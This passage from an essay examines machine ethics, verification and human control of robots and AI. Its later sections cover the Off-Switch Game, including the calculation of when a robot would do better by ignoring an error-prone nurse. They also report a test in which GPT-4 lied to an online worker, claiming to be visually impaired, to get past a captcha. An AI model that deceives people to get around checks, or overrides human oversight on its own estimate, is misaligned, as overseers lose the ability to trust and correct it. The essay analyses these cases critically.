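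Quartey uses learned models to supply the knowledge and keeps it in a form that people and planners can inspect. One system, LIMP, translates an instruction into explicit constraints and shows its interpretation, so a user could notice that the rug is missing. Another, REALM, updates a three-dimensional picture of the scene after the robot moves things. A third, PACTS, learns skills together with predictions of their effects, which lets the robot monitor its progress and replan.

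This is close to the combination Ghallab had in mind, though Quartey developed it independently of his note. It also has the same limit, since Quartey says people can assess such robots "under the assumptions of their models". The inspection helps only if the user reads the interpretation and notices what is missing.

### When the robot learns its own model

According to Nau's slides, hand-written models take a lot of work to write and debug, are sensitive to their original assumptions and are harder to adapt to new environments. The 2025 textbook addresses these drawbacks by adding learning to planning and acting, with chapters on all three for each main type of model. A later part covers language models, sensing and monitoring. In the first chapter, *Introduction*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) write that an agent can learn the expected effects of actions and the ways to perform them,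 among other things.

The book's main aim is to integrate the three functions, and it does not present learning as a source of guarantees. According to the *Preface*, some sections contain new material that nobody has yet implemented and tested. The first chapter raises the ethical challenge of developing these functions responsibly, and in his slides, Nau recommends Ghallab's *Responsible AI* as further reading.

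Whether a proof about a robot's behaviour still holds after the robot learns depends on what it learns. Patra and colleagues trained neural networks to choose methods when RAE has no time to plan, and in validation the networks agreed with UPOM on 65% to 91% of choices, depending on the setting. The networks choose only among methods that people have written, so a proof that a safety rule holds whichever methods RAE chooses would still hold after any amount of this learning. The paper contains no such proof, but this design would make one easier to attempt.

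Learning the effects of actions is riskier, because it changes the knowledge the proof relies on. A robot that has tried a grasp 50 times without failing might conclude that the grasp always works, but the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, by the same reasoning that applies to failure-free test hours. A planner could validly prove from the learned model that a plan with ten such grasps will succeed. If the failure rate were 6%, the plan would work only a little more than half the time.

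## Human responsibility, machine ethics and alignment

Even when engineers have proved that a robot obeys a rule, people chose that rule and decided that the robot was ready for use. In his lecture note, Ghallab writes that engineers can and must improve their methods for verifying machines, validating them and proving them reliable, but that responsibility for designing, using and deploying AI remains "ours". His reason is that technical methods cannot solve everything, including our ethical choices.

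Suppose, for example, that engineers have proved that the drawer of the hospital's medicine robot opens only on the right ward and only after a badge check. The pharmacist chose that rule over a stricter one, such as a fingerprint check. The managers accepted the assumption that nurses don't share badges, and they judged that the time saved was worth an occasional error. If someone with a borrowed badge takes the wrong drug, the proof is still valid, and the hospital has to ask the pharmacist and the managers about their decisions. Better verification can make those decisions easier to examine, because a proper proof requires engineers to state their assumptions. A manager who knows that the guarantee fails when nurses share badges has little excuse for ignoring the practice.

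### What engineers can specify

In the 2019 position paper, Ghallab asks whether engineers could reduce the social risks of AI by giving machines a capacity for moral judgement. He wants machines that are provably safer, more secure, intelligible, unbiased and respectful of privacy, and that follow society's rules. He thinks people understand these properties well enough to formalise and build in, and he wants technical standards for them. But he finds it unclear how to specify a weapon or an automated trader that uses moral principles to make ethical choices.

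The philosopher James Moor made a similar distinction in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built in the right limits, as with a cash machine that gives out the correct amount. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethical principles, and a full ethical agent also has the consciousness, intentions and free will that we attribute to people. Ghallab accepts the implicit kind. He thinks talk of "artificial moral agents" in the stronger senses can mislead people, and notes that some philosophers consider the notion illegitimate.

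The line is less clear than he suggests, because one of his formalisable properties, being unbiased, has several definitions that can conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved a result of this kind in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Suppose a bank's program flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100. In both groups the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of whom would have repaid, and 20 in group B, 4 of whom would have repaid. This means it wrongly flags 20% of the people who would have repaid in group A (10 of 50), but only 5% in group B (4 of 80).

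An imperfect program cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups if their default rates differ. Engineers can verify that the program meets whichever definition of fairness the bank chooses, but choosing one is a moral judgement. Even a property that engineers can formalise therefore requires an ethical choice that someone must be responsible for, which weakens Ghallab's distinction between the two kinds of property but strengthens his conclusion.

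Ghallab's other argument against moral machines is that they have no intrinsic motivations, desires or feelings that would make a moral choice mean anything to them. He makes a related point in his Rabat slides, where he calls AI "intelligence w/o thoughts". The argument works against the claim that a machine could be a full moral agent, one we could sensibly blame or praise. It is much weaker against someone who only wants a machine to behave as a decent person would, because a machine might do that without caring about anything.

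### Verified ethical choices

Michael Fisher has extended his method for verifying a robot's decisions to ethics. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster give an agent a list of ethical principles, ranked by importance. The agent works out which principles each available plan would violate and prefers the plan with the least serious violations.

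Suppose an unmanned aircraft has lost its engine and can come down on a busy road, in a field of cows or on an empty barn. If the ranking puts people before animals and animals before property, the aircraft should choose the barn. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their agent always selects the most ethical plan available, given the ranking and its beliefs.

This is the best technical answer to Ghallab's question about what a specification could be. It is precise, engineers can check it, and it doesn't depend on the machine having desires or feelings. It also deals with situations in which every option breaks a rule, which simple safety rules handle badly. For example, an aircraft that was only forbidden to hit people, animals or property would have no permitted action if every option meant hitting one of them.

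The proof still takes the ranking as given. People must decide whether animals come before property, and whether a one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone should outweigh the certain destruction of a museum. The agent may also believe that the barn is empty when a family is sheltering in it. Dennis and colleagues do not claim to have settled such questions. Their method is compatible with Ghallab's view of responsibility, because whoever approved the ranking can be asked to defend it. Ghallab's texts do not discuss this work, and his remark that "ethics by design" can be very misleading seems too broad to be fair to it.

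### Machines that learn what people want

Another approach avoids writing the values down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Ghallab cites this book when he discusses the ambition to build machines aligned with human values by construction.

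Ghallab doubts that aligning machines with human values can succeed, because machines would have to learn our values from our specifications or our behaviour, and our behaviour is not very coherent. It took centuries of moral effort to produce documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and people still regularly violate those rights. He doubts even more that we could pause rapid technical development until all our machines were aligned.

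The point about human rights is weaker than it looks. Governments violate the Declaration largely because nobody can force them to comply, but the maker of a machine has far more control over its design than the United Nations has over a government. Incoherent human behaviour is a more serious problem for Russell, though his proposal partly answers it.

That answer is the machine's uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a simple case. A robot can take an action whose value to a person is U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know U. If the person knows U and decides rationally, letting the person decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U], the expected value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching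 off.

Suppose the hospital robot is considering a short cut through a ward. It estimates an 80% chance that the staff would welcome this, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it would wake patients, which is worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot first asks a nurse who knows the answer, and goes ahead only if the nurse approves, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to accept human control even without a separate rule about obedience.

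If the busy nurse gives the wrong answer with probability q, the value of asking falls to 8 − 12q. This is below 4 when the nurse is wrong more than a third of the time, and the robot then does better, by its own estimate, to ignore the nurse. The robot also gains nothing from asking once it is certain what the staff want, even if it is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise both limits. Ghallab's worry about inconsistent people therefore applies here too, although occasional mistakes do not ruin the scheme.

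Preferences are also hard to learn from behaviour because people make mistakes. A nurse who skips handwashing may care more about speed than hygiene, or may care about hygiene but be exhausted. Russell wants machines to allow for human limitations when interpreting behaviour, and gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who played losing moves against a computer but obviously wanted to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that observation alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes, even if the machine favours simple explanations. Someone has to supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these are partly value judgements.

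Ghallab does not discuss Russell's use of uncertainty, so his short objection does not answer the most original part of the proposal. His texts suggest another objection, though he does not direct it at Russell. Ghallab complains that most work on AI ethics is "individualistic", because it deals with issues such as privacy and fairness to each user and gives too little attention to social cohesion and the values behind democracy and the rule of law. A machine could learn each user's preferences perfectly and still contribute to a society that few of those users would have chosen. Russell does consider conflicts between people's preferences, but people again have to decide how to weigh them.

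Russell and Ghallab also differ about timing. In the interview *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), Russell describes the control problem as how to ensure that AI systems never act against human interests. He compares today's developers to someone who wants to pile up enriched uranium for a power station but has no idea how to stop it from exploding. He argues that developers should stop until they can say how they will control what they are building. Ghallab expects deployment to continue whether or not the machines are aligned, so he relies more on law, public scrutiny and the conduct of researchers.

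### Who answers for an unpredictable machine

Saying that responsibility is "ours" does not identify who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be nobody to hold responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know roughly what it will do and can control it. When a machine learns in use, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, so it would be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine instead would be pointless.

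The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths such a weapon causes, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

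One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they cannot predict the exact result. Someone who releases a tiger in a park is responsible for the danger, even without knowing whom it will bite. By the same reasoning, a hospital that lets a robot go on learning after its last safety check is responsible for that decision. Verification can narrow Matthias's responsibility gap, provided that it still holds as the machine learns. If engineers have proved that a robot's speed stays below walking pace whatever it learns, its makers know something important about its future behaviour.

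The law can also require compensation without finding anyone at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, that they place on the market after 9 December 2026. This helps an injured patient but doesn't settle who, if anyone, is morally responsible, since a company can owe compensation for a defect that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

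Another risk is blaming the person nearest the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate and its software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but a company can too easily satisfy a general demand for human responsibility by assigning one person to monitor the system.

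Ghallab writes mostly about duties that apply before harm occurs. He holds that every member of society is to some extent responsible for harmful uses of technology, and that scientists and their institutions have particular responsibilities because they can study possible uses, try to foresee long-term risks and look for ways to avoid them. They can also spread knowledge and take part in public debate. In 2019 he added that researchers do not fully control the direction of AI but can at least influence what they work on. He also rejected the view that, in fast-moving fields such as AI, science is neutral and society alone decides how to use it.

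He has returned to that subject in a preprint listed by LAAS-CNRS, *Des valeurs en science : neutralité ou engagement ?* ("Values in science: neutrality or engagement?"). French researchers have been debating this more widely. In *Entre liberté et responsabilité*, COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, sees no conflict in principle between a researcher's public engagement and the norms of research. It wants researchers to distinguish facts from opinions but considers it an illusion that they could shed their values completely.

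Ghallab's account covers what researchers ought to do, but not how a court or a bereaved family should divide the blame between a programmer, a supplier and a hospital. He does not address the responsibility gap directly. He also concedes that academic research has only marginal influence over the direction of technology, which makes the question harder. If a few companies make most of the decisions, calling responsibility "ours" should not mean that everyone carries an equal share.

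### Weapons, regulation and public trials

For Ghallab, human control includes deciding which machines should exist at all, and autonomous weapons are the clearest case. In 2019 he supported the open letter calling for a ban on them and wanted studies and regulations to follow. He worried that these weapons are cheaper than other heavy military technology and easier for rogue groups to obtain, and that arms-trade agreements did not cover military robots and drones. In the later lecture note, he reported that the UN supported a ban, but that there was no international agreement and the most powerful countries firmly opposed one and were developing the weapons.

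Ghallab says that the methods used to contain nuclear weapons are unworkable for AI because civilian technology is easy to adapt for military use, but a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same problem. He does not say how inspectors would tell a delivery drone from a weapon after a software update. A ban might still be worth having without good inspections. Countries agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, though lasers have many civilian uses and the agreement has no inspection system. A ban on autonomous weapons might restrain governments that care about their reputations, but it would do less to stop rogue groups.

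For civilian AI, he considers ethics guidelines and company commitments useful but insufficient, and sees a more urgent need for regulation and public policy. He argues that companies' own charters do little to change their economic incentives. Companies often neglect known methods for protecting security and privacy because they have little incentive to use them, and they profit from collecting data about behaviour as long as it is legal.

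The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it automatically, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

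This is much more specific than Ghallab's call for vigilance, but it does not cover systems used only for military purposes and cannot give the overseer more time. A nurse can reject a suggested diagnosis after reading it, but has little chance of stopping a robot that is two metres from a patient and needs almost that distance to brake. In such cases, human control depends on what the designers decided beforehand.

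Ghallab also wants society to examine a technology before it spreads. His 2019 test of social acceptability covers employment, the sharing of resources, human rights and international relations, as well as the long-term effects he mentioned in the interview. He argues that regulation can take decades to catch up and that nobody has models that reliably predict a technology's social effects, so AI researchers and social scientists should run experiments together before large-scale deployment.

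A hospital, for example, could use delivery robots on half its wards for a year. Besides counting delivery errors, researchers could measure whether nurses spend more time with patients and find out what happens to the porters. These findings would be more informative than asking whether the nurses like the robots. The trial would not show what happens to a town when every large employer replaces its porters. A company that has to wait a year may also lose its market to one that doesn't, so Ghallab's proposal needs regulators who can require such trials. He does not explain which products should need one.

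The same uncertainty affects his use of the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. He did not tell CNRS Le Journal how serious or how likely a harm must be before governments apply the principle to AI. That threshold could affect whether they allow driverless cars that might save lives.

### From "unfounded fears" to low controllability

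In 2019 Ghallab sorted the public's attitudes to AI into uncritical expectations, legitimate concerns and "unfounded fears". The unfounded fears were about the "singularity", the "currently improbable" prospect of machines with intentions, emotions and consciousness that might take control of humans. He treated privacy and the manipulation of opinion as legitimate concerns.

His later texts give more weight to control. In the lecture note, Ghallab describes machines that hold a great deal of information about the people they talk to and can manipulate them to optimise sometimes dubious criteria. He sees this as a threat to human autonomy and freedom. In the abstract for his February 2026 seminar, he names "low controllability" as a distinctive problem of AI and singles out autonomous agents as a reason for greater concern about ethical alignment. He does not say there that machines might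 take over, which is a separate claim from their being hard to control, so this is a change of emphasis and not a retraction.

In the 2024 interview, Russell gave an example from a test of the hacking ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. He said that when GPT-4 encountered a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, it told an online worker that it was a visually impaired person who needed help reading the puzzle.

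In a test, GPT-4 lied to someone simply to get past a puzzle. This one lie is not evidence that machines are about to take control of humanity, or that they have emotions or consciousness, but it suggests that Ghallab framed the question of losing control too narrowly in 2019, when he tied it to machines with an inner life. The example also complicates his claim that AI can help only with means, not with the choice of goals. An agent given a goal by people has to set itself intermediate goals, as Ghallab's own planning systems do whenever they break a task into smaller ones, and people may never have approved them.

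Russell was more worried about what such systems would do once they could plan. He told Bello that the greatest possible risk would come from giving AI systems the ability to make long-term plans and direct access to the world through the internet, email and bank accounts. At the time he thought the public models were poor planners, though company executives were telling him that the next generation would be much better. Ghallab has spent his career trying to give machines the ability to plan. In his systems, people write the methods and the planner chooses among them, which limits what the machine can attempt. An agent that can write its own programs and use them on the open internet has no such limit unless someone imposes one.
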